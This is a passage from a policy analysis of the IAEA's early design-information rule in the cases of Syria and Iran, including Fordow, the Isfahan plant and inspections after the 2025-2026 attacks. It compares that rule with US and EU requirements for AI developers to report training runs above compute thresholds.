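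These discoveries make the 2011 assessment much more convincing, because a government has little reason to make tonnes of reactor fuel without a reactor. The IAEA still used the words "very likely" in its new report, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Murphy (2026) reports that Grossi said the reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons. Grossi also said nobody could judge the former government's intentions.

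On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding of non-compliance. Syria will keep the uranium under IAEA surveillance, and the Board encouraged it to continue the excavation. The agency resolved the matter of the missing design information only after fifteen years and a change of government.

### Fordow and the letter of September 2009

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant". The plant was already under construction. Iran said the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, and promised more information later.

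Four days later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly accused Iran of building a secret enrichment plant. Iran answered that it had already told the agency, as Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* records. Iran did tell the agency first, but the timing suggests that it did so because it had learned, or feared, that others had found the plant.

Iran then supplied a preliminary questionnaire in October and let inspectors visit every area of the plant on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA confirmed that the building matched Iran's description. The plant had space for 16 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges), with about 3,000 machines in total. Workers had installed the mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets but no centrifuges.

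Iran said it had chosen the Fordow site because of military threats. The large enrichment plant at Natanz was a possible target, so the country's atomic energy organisation had asked for a protected place where enrichment could continue after an attack. The military body responsible for such shelters gave it the site in the second half of 2007.

The threat of attack was real: Israel bombed Dair Alzour in the same half-year, and Fordow itself was attacked in June 2025. Fordow's size is also compatible with a backup plant. Its 3,000 centrifuges would have been only 6 per cent of the 50,000 planned for Natanz, but Iran was feeding uranium into just 3,936 centrifuges there on 2 November 2009.

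Fear of an attack explains why Iran chose a mountain for Fordow better than it explains why Iran sent the IAEA nothing for about two years. Iran could have used the safeguards agreement's protections for sensitive designs. It might still have worried about leaks, since a backup site is more useful if an enemy does not know where it is, but a first notice could have mentioned an enrichment plant and left a dispute about its exact location for later.

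### When did Iran decide?

Iran said that it decided to build Fordow and began construction in the second half of 2007. This timing helped Iran's case, because both events would have come after it suspended the modified rule in March 2007.

The agency had evidence of earlier activity. Commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Several governments also gave the agency detailed design information, which matched what inspectors saw, and alleged that design work had begun in 2006.

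None of this proves that Iran had decided earlier to build an enrichment plant. Iran said in December 2009 that the area had originally been intended for shelters with various uses, so the first tunnels could have had another purpose. Design work can also start before a government commits to a project. The IAEA asked for the original drawings and access to the companies that designed the plant, which could have settled the matter, but by February 2010 Iran had provided neither. In November 2011 the agency reported that it had received some clarification but still needed more.

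The agency noted that Iran's failure to report the plant was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements even if Iran had decided to build it in the second half of 2007, so it did not have to settle the date to find a breach. The Board repeated this conclusion in a November 2009 resolution circulated by the United Nations (2009). The Board also criticised Iran for building the plant in defiance of the Security Council's demand to suspend enrichment.

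### The two deadlines applied

The IAEA reported in November 2011 that Iran had moved the first nuclear material to Fordow on 17 October, in two cylinders from Natanz. The deadline under the original Code 3.1 was 180 days earlier, on 20 April 2011. The table shows how the two versions of Code 3.1 apply to both projects.

| | Dair Alzour reactor | Fordow enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear material | Had not arrived when Israel bombed the site | 17 October 2011 |
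| Original deadline | 180 days before the first fuel | 20 April 2011 |
| Modified deadline | Decision to build, years before September 2007 | Second half of 2007 at the latest |
| First notice to the IAEA | None from Assad's government | 21 September 2009 |

Iran's letter about Fordow came 576 days before the deadline under the old rule and about 25 months before uranium entered the plant. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad relied on that rule at the time. According to Arms Control Today's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, he told reporters in New York that Iran had reported the plant 18 months early and deserved appreciation.

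Under the modified rule, the same letter was about 21 to 27 months late by Iran's own dates, or at least 32 months late if Iran had decided in 2006. The full questionnaire, due 180 days before construction, was also overdue.

The original rule would have allowed Iran to dig the halls, lay the pipes and erect the building for transformers and water chillers without telling the IAEA. When the three governments accused Iran in 2009, it would still have had 19 months before its deadline.

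Iran gave notice of Fordow late, but inspectors still had a long time to study the plant. They carried out five design verification visits by mid-February 2010, more than a year before the original deadline. They could also follow changes in the plant's purpose, as Iran added research to the declared work in September 2010 and raised the planned enrichment level from 5 to 20 per cent in June 2011. If Iran had first described Fordow on 20 April 2011, it would have changed that description within about two months.

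Under the original rule, Syria's deadline depended on when it planned to bring fuel into the reactor. If that was before 4 March 2008, the design information was already overdue when Israel attacked. This is plausible, because Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026) reports that Grossi said the reactor was almost finished and only needed its fuel. If Syria had planned to bring in the fuel later, the original rule would not yet have required the information when the attack took place.

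Even under the original, more lenient rule, Syria should have reported the fuel plant at least 180 days before uranium arrived. The 73 tonnes of natural uranium amount to 7.3 effective kilograms, far above the one-kilogram threshold for a facility. In 2011 the Board could accuse Syria only over the reactor, because the evidence that Syria had also broken the original rule was discovered later.

### How each kind of evidence helped

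Intelligence from governments provided the first lead in Syria and the early design details at Fordow. The agency learned from it what a building was for, which is hard to determine from overhead images. But governments decide when to share intelligence, and in the Syrian case they waited until the building had been destroyed. Amano said the agency regretted both the delay and the use of force before it could establish the facts.

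An earlier warning might have allowed inspectors to ask for a visit while the reactor was still standing. Syria had no Additional Protocol, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* points out, so the agency would probably have had to request a special inspection. Syria could have refused, but that would at least have put the question before the Board before most of the physical evidence was lost.

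Satellite images were most useful for measuring and dating construction. Images of both sites existed for years before anyone publicly identified the sites as nuclear. At Fordow, they showed work on a mountain that Iran could explain as building military shelters. At Dair Alzour, the building's disguise made its purpose harder to recognise. Once the agency knew what to look for, it could use old images to check other governments' claims and the replies from Iran and Syria.

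The environmental samples were less conclusive. The uranium particles at Dair Alzour indicated a link to nuclear work but did not prove that the building was a reactor. At Fordow, samples from two tanks contained a few particles of depleted uranium like those found at Natanz, and Iran said it had brought the tanks from there. Samples taken up to April 2011 showed no enriched uranium. This supported Iran's statement that the plant had not started operating, but did not show when Iran had decided to build it.

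The states' own declarations gave inspectors the most detail, as well as access. Iran's questionnaire let them compare each part of Fordow with a stated design. Syria's 2026 letter led them to uranium hidden behind walls, which they had not found in eighteen years of investigation. But Iran submitted its questionnaire after Fordow was exposed, and Syria sent its letter after a revolution, so these declarations are poor evidence that states report secret projects when the rule requires it.

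### Did the rule deter anyone?

The modified rule deterred neither project. Syria appears to have accepted the risk of breaking it to keep the reactor secret, and Iran first rejected the rule and then kept Fordow secret. Both governments had stronger reasons to hide the sites than to avoid a complaint about design information.

It is harder to tell whether the rule has deterred other governments. There is little public evidence when a government abandons a secret plant for fear of discovery, and no scandal when one reports its plant on time. The failures at Dair Alzour and Fordow are therefore not enough to establish how often the rule works, but they confirm the weakness that the Iraqi case had suggested.

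The rule may have had a smaller effect on Iran. Iran dated its decision after March 2007, in the period for which it claimed a legal excuse. If that date was false, Iran at least wanted to avoid admitting an earlier breach. But the date may have been true, and even a false one would show only that the rule influenced Iran's explanation, since Iran went ahead with construction either way.

### Confidence about other sites and the ten announced plants

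After Fordow, the agency had to ask whether Iran was hiding anything else. Early notice is useful partly because of what inspectors can infer when a state gives none. Suppose ten of 100 similar states are building a new enrichment plant. If eight of the ten report their plants, two of the 92 silent states are building one, or about 2 per cent. If only one of the ten reports its plant, nine of the 99 silent states are building one, or about 9 per cent. Inspectors then learn almost nothing from a state's silence, because the likelihood that it is building a plant has barely fallen from the original 10 per cent.

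The discovery of Fordow moved Iran towards the second case. It showed that Iran could keep a large project secret, and Iran maintained that it had been entitled to do so. Syria later gave a practical reason for this kind of suspicion, because its unreported reactor turned out to have an unreported fuel plant and store.

Iran told inspectors in October 2009 that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities in operation or under construction. The agency asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any either. Iran replied in December that it would inform the agency of the "existence of any other nuclear facility" in accordance with its safeguards agreement. This reply did not rule out plants that Iran had decided to build but had not started.

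By then, Iran had announced it intended to build ten more enrichment plants. Officials reportedly said they had already chosen five of the locations. On 2 December 2009 the agency asked whether this was true and, if Iran had decided to build the plants, requested the designs and construction schedules. Iran replied on 17 December that it was applying the 1976 text and would provide the required information "if necessary".

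The announcement may have been political bluster. Ten plants would have been a very large undertaking for a country that was still installing centrifuges in its first large one. The modified rule required Iran to provide preliminary information as soon as it had chosen sites and committed itself to building. If it had made no real decision, no information was due, and it could have said so. Iran's answer did not make clear whether it had decided to build, so the agency could not tell whether the announcement was a threat or a construction programme.

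In August 2010 a news agency reported that Iran had chosen the locations for its new enrichment plants, and Iranian officials said that work on one plant would begin around March 2011. In August 2011 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi, reportedly said that the country would not need new enrichment plants for two years. In November 2011 the IAEA was still waiting for a substantive reply from Iran and told its Board that it could not fully verify or report on the matter.

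## 2015 to 2026: Iran's return to the rule, its second halt and the Isfahan enrichment plant

Iran applied the modified Code 3.1 again from January 2016, under a nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped again on 23 February 2021. It then announced new reactors without giving the IAEA early design information. In June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but Israel attacked Iran the next day, before inspectors could visit. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

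### The 2015 deal and the halt of 2021

The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran agreed to apply the modified code in full for as long as its safeguards agreement remained in force. Unlike several of the limits on enrichment, this commitment had no end date. The commitment took effect on 16 January 2016. Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally on the same day, according to the IAEA's quarterly report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025).

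In the agency's view, Iran was promising something it already owed, because its 2003 letter still bound it. The deal brought Iran back to the rule, but it also made compliance one of the concessions Iran offered in exchange for sanctions relief. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), affirmed that full implementation would help build confidence in the programme's peaceful nature. Iran had long described the modified code in similar terms, as a voluntary step.

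The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the additional inspection measures if sanctions relief did not follow. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the modified code and the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA's claim did not depend on the deal. In February 2024 the agency again reminded Iran that Article 39 of its safeguards agreement ruled out a unilateral change. If the rule had been only a term of the deal, Iran would have had a reasonable case for suspending it, since the United States had already stopped keeping its side.

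Iran's duty had a narrower legal basis in 2021 than in 2010, because the deal had ended the earlier Security Council resolutions, including the one that ordered Iran to apply the rule. The IAEA Board considers those resolutions in force again from 28 September 2025, after the European parties to the deal used its snapback mechanism. For more than four and a half years after the halt, the agency could therefore rely only on the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran rejects the resolutions' return as unlawful, and its mission in Vienna says in a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr (2026) that some permanent members of the Council do too.

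### Reactors the agency learned of from public statements

In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated on its website that the country had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November, Vice-President Mohammad Eslami said that excavation for the main building of the IR-360 reactor would begin "in the coming days". The organisation also announced on its website that construction work on the Iran Hormoz nuclear power plants had started by order of the president.

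The IAEA told its Board that, by June 2026, it had not received early design information for any of these announced reactors. Under the modified code, preliminary information was due when Iran decided to build the reactors, and choosing the sites is good evidence that it had decided. The full questionnaire was due 180 days before construction. If excavation for the IR-360 began on 1 December 2023 and counts as construction, that deadline was 4 June 2023, around the time Iran was announcing its sites.

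Iran was not hiding these projects, so the agency could learn of them without the rule, but it lacked their technical descriptions. A press statement does not give inspectors a building layout to compare with satellite images or a basis for requesting changes before workers pour the concrete. The agency told the Board that the missing designs significantly obstructed its ability to verify the new plants.

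Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol on the same day, which made the loss worse. It has since sent no updated declarations of its ten-year plans, so the agency has had neither the early plans nor the later notice of a decision to build.

Iran has continued to declare some plants before finishing them. Its 22 declared facilities include the Karun nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, which was in the early stages of construction in February 2026 and held no nuclear material. Iran has in effect been choosing which unfinished plants to report and when, so the agency gets some designs but inspectors cannot treat the list of declared facilities as complete.

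In its June 2026 report, the agency said that among states with significant nuclear activities where it was implementing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran was not applying the modified code. It had told the Board almost the same thing in November 2009. This comparison leaves out states with little nuclear activity and any state where the agency cannot apply its agreement at all, but no other country with a substantial programme under these inspections had followed Iran's example in seventeen years.

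### The Isfahan plant

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. On the same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment facility, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. The agency requested immediate access to examine the plant's design and check the plant against it, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities that day and the agency cancelled the visit.

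Iran's notice was probably late under the modified code. It concerned a new facility, which suggests that Iran had decided to build it some time before. The notice may also have been late under the original code. If Iran brought uranium into the plant before 9 December 2025, it gave less than 180 days' notice. The agency cannot check this because it does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material.

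The agency renewed its request on 6 February 2026. Iran replied the same day that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", but did not state whether the plant had held uranium at the time. On 18 February the agency offered to examine the design somewhere other than the plant, for example at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. It hoped to visit the plant immediately afterwards to confirm that it had been attacked. The exchange appears in the February edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

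By 13 November 2026 Iran had allowed neither the visit nor the examination. In a confidential report that day, the agency said it "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that had been targeted in 2025. A senior diplomat said the plant's location and condition remained unknown.

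### Why the declaration gives little assurance

Iran told the agency that the plant existed and was at Isfahan. The agency accepts first notices almost as brief, and its guidance allows the exact location to follow later. That leniency makes sense for a reactor years from receiving fuel, because the state has time to fill in the details before inspectors need them. It makes less sense for an enrichment plant that may already have been finished when Iran declared it.

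Without the location, inspectors cannot visit the plant, and analysts do not know which buildings or tunnel entrances to watch. They cannot judge whether a truck in a satellite image is bringing equipment to the plant or removing rubble from another part of the site. They also cannot confirm Iran's statement that the plant came under attack.

Without the design, the agency does not know how much uranium the plant could enrich or to what level. It cannot make a good estimate from Iran's supply of centrifuges either, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and test them.

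Even a small plant would matter because of the uranium Iran already had. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

Separative work units measure the effort of enrichment. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units if a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, but only about 2.2 units if it starts with 60 per cent material and leaves a remainder at 20 per cent. A plant too small to be of much concern on its own could therefore be important if Iran still has its 60 per cent uranium. In March 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said he believed that a significant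 amount of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, where diplomats say the new plant is too.

The declaration may even help Iran explain away a later discovery. If a foreign government found an unknown centrifuge hall at Isfahan, Iran could say it was the plant it declared in 2025. The agency would have no drawing or map reference to check this claim against. It could still object to the missing design and the refused visit, but it could not easily show that the hall was a second, undeclared plant.

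### Inspections after the attacks of June 2025

Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency assessed that the attacks had affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also affected the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, now called Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

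Bombing also makes existing design information out of date. An inspector's drawing of a centrifuge hall is of limited use if the hall has collapsed or Iran has moved the equipment. The agency therefore asked for updated questionnaires for the damaged facilities and a special report on their uranium. Until it receives these, it has detailed prewar records of the plants but no verified account of what is there now.

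On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement. The agency would request inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. Iran would report on the damaged ones within a month of completing the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate the next steps. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement, but offered to adapt inspection methods to its security concerns.

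Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. Iran agreed to report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and inspectors would continue to give advance notice of visits to undamaged ones. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi said that the text reconciled Iran's new law with its existing obligations.

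Iran carried out part of the bargain. In October and November 2025, inspectors visited the three declared units at the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four other undamaged facilities in Tehran. The November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) acknowledges that Iran had begun to provide access, but Iran never submitted the special report on the damaged facilities.

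On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stocks and its compliance with the restored Security Council resolutions. Iran told him the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the vote had disrupted cooperation with the agency. Inspectors were indeed gaining access when the Board acted, but Iranian officials had publicly called the agreement void before the vote, and Iran had still not reported on the damaged facilities more than two months after the agreement.

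Inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities for a while even without the agreement. By late February 2026 Iran had admitted them to all of these facilities at least once since the June attacks, except the Karun power plant. Karun contained no nuclear material to count, but without a visit inspectors could not check the early construction of a plant whose design Iran had declared.

### The attacks of 2026 and the votes in the Board

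These visits ended when the new war began on 28 February and the agency again stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the operating reactor at Bushehr.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. They also examined recently updated design questionnaires for its three units, so Iran was still sending some design information. But it provided nothing on the status of any other declared facility during that reporting period.

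On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. According to the text published by the IAEA, the Board called on Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and facility designs without delay, and to grant the access needed to verify it. The Board also stressed Iran's duty to apply the modified code and to supply preliminary design information.

A week later, US President Donald Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle the future of Iran's enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian version of the agency's November report. Iran then refused repeated requests to inspect the Tehran research reactor and a Tehran laboratory that had escaped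 the 2025 attacks.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy notes that this was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, and that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto its decisions.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. They argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's Statute obliged the Board to report its June 2025 finding, and that the Board had postponed this five times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Iran's mission called the resolution political and blamed the situation on the attacks.

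The Board based that finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain signs of nuclear material at undeclared places, not on the missing reactor designs or the Isfahan plant. In the Syrian case, a secret reactor and its missing design information had been enough for a finding of non-compliance. The Board has insisted that Iran follow the modified code and demanded the designs, but it has reported Iran to the Council over other failures.

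On 27 October, Grossi suggested to the Security Council that the two sides could revisit the Cairo agreement. A week later, Iran wrote back to the agency that continuing American threats against its nuclear facilities made normal inspections impossible. In its 13 November report, the agency still encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says*.

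The Board met the following week, and Grossi told it that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A few days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that inspectors would not enter the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

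### Iran's security argument

Iran has a serious grievance, because Israel and the United States bombed plants that were under IAEA inspection. The second round of attacks began two days after Iranian and American negotiators met in Geneva. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2025 that the attacks had caused the breakdown in inspections (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

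The note published by Mehr also makes the legal argument that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for applying it in wartime. It criticizes Grossi for not condemning the attacks and the agency for failing to act on Iranian warnings in November 2023 and on 11 June 2025, two days before the first bombs fell. Grossi did tell the Board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he cited resolutions calling such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States by name, which he did not do.

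He answers the legal argument by saying that Iran is still a party to the NPT and that its duties do not disappear in a war. At a press conference in September 2026, covered by Asharq Al-Awsat, he said he would not put inspectors in danger, but that the agency could arrange safe visits when there was work to do. Its teams had made such visits near the front line in Ukraine. The four Western powers also said there was no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran had less reason to be reassured by their statement, because the United States had bombed the sites and was still threatening to bomb them again.

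Danger to inspectors is a good reason to delay a visit to a damaged tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran cannot submit a written report or show drawings in an office in Tehran. Iran's better argument for refusing those requests is secrecy. A report on where the 60 per cent uranium is stored, or a plan of the Isfahan plant, would help anyone planning another attack. Iran would have to trust that the agency could keep such information from the governments that had bombed Iran.

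An incident at Fordow shortly before the first attacks damaged that trust. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna when they should have returned them to the agency's working space at the facility. The agency gave the pages back to the Iranian authorities on 26 May and called their removal an oversight that it regretted. It said the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

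Iran called the inspectors' conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement and in August withdrew its acceptance of the two involved. The agency replied that the withdrawal was unjustified because nobody had breached confidentiality. Both positions are understandable. Iran had evidence that the agency had failed to keep sensitive papers where they belonged, but none that an outsider had seen them. The agency was judging its own staff, and its assurance that the contents were harmless could not satisfy a government whose plant came under attack within weeks.

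### Did declared designs help the attackers?

Iranian media have gone further and alleged that the agency passed confidential information to Israel. A June 2026 article by Mehr makes this claim without evidence. The agency's reports do not identify where the attackers got their information, so a leak remains possible. The pattern of attacks is only a rough test of whether reporting a plant makes it a target.

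| Site | What the state had given the IAEA | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Iranian facilities with nuclear material | Declared facilities under inspection | Affected in June 2025 |
| Khondab reactor, under construction | Declared facility under inspection | Affected in June 2025 |
| Thirteen other Iranian facilities | Declared facilities under inspection | Unaffected in June 2025 |
| Heavy-water plant near Arak | No design due under Code 3.1 | Damaged in June 2025 and March 2026 |
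| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declaration without an exact location | Attacked, according to Iran |
| Dair Alzour reactor, Syria | Nothing | Destroyed in September 2007 |

The attackers appear to have chosen targets by their importance, mainly plants that could enrich uranium, process it or produce plutonium. That the other thirteen facilities were unaffected suggests they were not working through the agency's list. The heavy-water plant and Dair Alzour show that a site can be attacked even when the state has submitted no design for it. If Iran is right about the Isfahan plant, the attackers reached a site whose exact location the agency did not have, though they may have been aiming at the tunnels for another reason.

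The attackers could have obtained much of what they needed from other sources. The agency's public reports list Iran's declared facilities by name and location, and satellite companies sell images of them. Several governments also had their own detailed design information about Fordow, so they did not need Iran's questionnaire to know what was inside the mountain.

Design information could still help an attacker who already knows a plant's location, for example by showing the thickness of a roof or the position of a power supply, and old intelligence may miss later changes. Early notice also carries a risk that notice of an established plant does not, because when a government has only just decided to build, its letter to the agency may be the first record of the project outside the country. A leak could then reveal a site that foreign intelligence services had not yet found.

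A state can reduce this risk by showing sensitive drawings to inspectors only on its own premises. This works only if inspectors follow the procedure, which they had failed to do with the Fordow pages. It also does not hide the plant's location from the inspectors who must eventually visit it. The agency offered to examine the Isfahan design in Tehran, which would have let Iran keep the drawings in the country, but almost nine months later Iran had still not shown it the drawings.

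## 2023 to 2026: when AI developers have been asked to report training runs

In October 2023, more than thirty years after the IAEA moved its deadline for design information to the decision to build, the US government ordered AI developers to report both planned and ongoing training runs. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union now requires developers to give notice, but they may be able to do so after training has started.

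A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European threshold for giving notice is 10^25 FLOP, and the American one was 10^26.

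Developers can estimate compute before they train anything. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, but cannot test what the model can do until at least part of the training is over. Compute is therefore a convenient trigger for early notice, although the European Commission (2025) acknowledges that it is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities.

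### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

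Like the modified Code 3.1, the order covered projects that had not yet started, but it set no date for the first report. Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis", and the order did not define what would demonstrate an intent to develop a model. A budget request or an order for chips might have counted, or the government might have had to wait for a formal decision.

The threshold was also worded awkwardly. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences). Read literally, this wording excludes planned runs, so the order makes sense only if companies had to count the operations they intended to use.

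The order also required anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days, or in 29 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Because a company had to report a cluster while still developing it, the government could have learned of the hardware well before the first large run, but it would not have learned from that report what the company planned to train or when.

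A third provision directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who did business with them to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The duty to report would arise from a transaction, which leaves records with both parties and is easier to date than an intention.

The department implemented the reporting requirement through a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that officials had identified as developing or planning to develop such models, so a company they had overlooked would not have received it.

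### The rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The threshold would apply to the planned run, which removed the awkwardness in the order.

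Suppose the rule were in force and a company decided on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, reserved the hardware on 1 May, and trained from 1 September to 30 November. Its 15 April notice would have to include every run planned up to 15 October, so BIS would learn of this run 45 days after the decision and 139 days before training began.

For runs planned well ahead, the rule would have given about three to six months' notice, depending on where the start fell between two reporting dates. The date of the decision would have mattered less than under Code 3.1. A company that decided a year in advance would not have had to report the run until it was within six months of starting, and BIS would not have needed to establish when the directors made the decision.

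Under the proposed quarterly schedule, a company that decided quickly could start a training run, and even finish it, before its next notice was due. If it decided on 16 July to start a run on 1 August, the next notice would be due on 15 October, 75 days after the start, and a run of a few weeks would already be over. BIS could have closed this gap by requiring notice before any run began, but its proposal did not.

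The company's first notice would also have been brief, identifying the activity. BIS would then have sent questions, which had to cover the planned training, its security and any test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. This resembles the step from a preliminary notice to a full design questionnaire. In the example, if BIS had sent its questions on 15 April, the answers would have been due on 15 May, more than three months before training. The rule gave BIS no power to approve the run or make the company wait.

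BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This included later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving scores for its outputs. But the threshold applied to each run, and the definition left unclear where one run ended and the next began. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

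BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, a small burden for an industry of this size. The government wanted the reports partly to learn whether American companies would supply the models its defence industry needed, and partly to learn whether those models were safe. The proposal does not mention the IAEA or its rules on early design information.

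The proposed reporting requirements were still not final in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Donald Trump rescinded the order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the rescinded order.

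### The European two-week notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after this threshold is met "or it becomes known that it will be met".

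The second half of that sentence can move the deadline ahead of training. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total compute before starting the main training run, since planning and allocation happen before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week limit for notifying the Commission applies. If it is below, developers should keep monitoring their compute use and notify the Commission if they later find that the model will exceed the threshold.

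The Act does not specify which event makes the threshold "known". In the example, there are three plausible dates:

| When the company knows | Latest notice | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| It decides on the run, 1 March | 15 March | 170 days before training |
| It reserves the hardware, 1 May | 15 May | 109 days before training |
| It completes its estimate, 31 August | 14 September | 13 days after training starts |

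The recital supports the first or second date, because a company that has set aside hardware for 2 × 10^26 operations must already have a rough idea of the total. The guidelines are compatible with the third, since they require only an estimate before the run and count the notice period from that estimate. A company that used the whole two weeks would have to explain why this was "without delay", but the Commission might find it hard to show that the company had known earlier.

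A developer just above the European threshold could also finish training within the two weeks, before its notice was due. A cluster at the old American reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10^25 operations in about three days.

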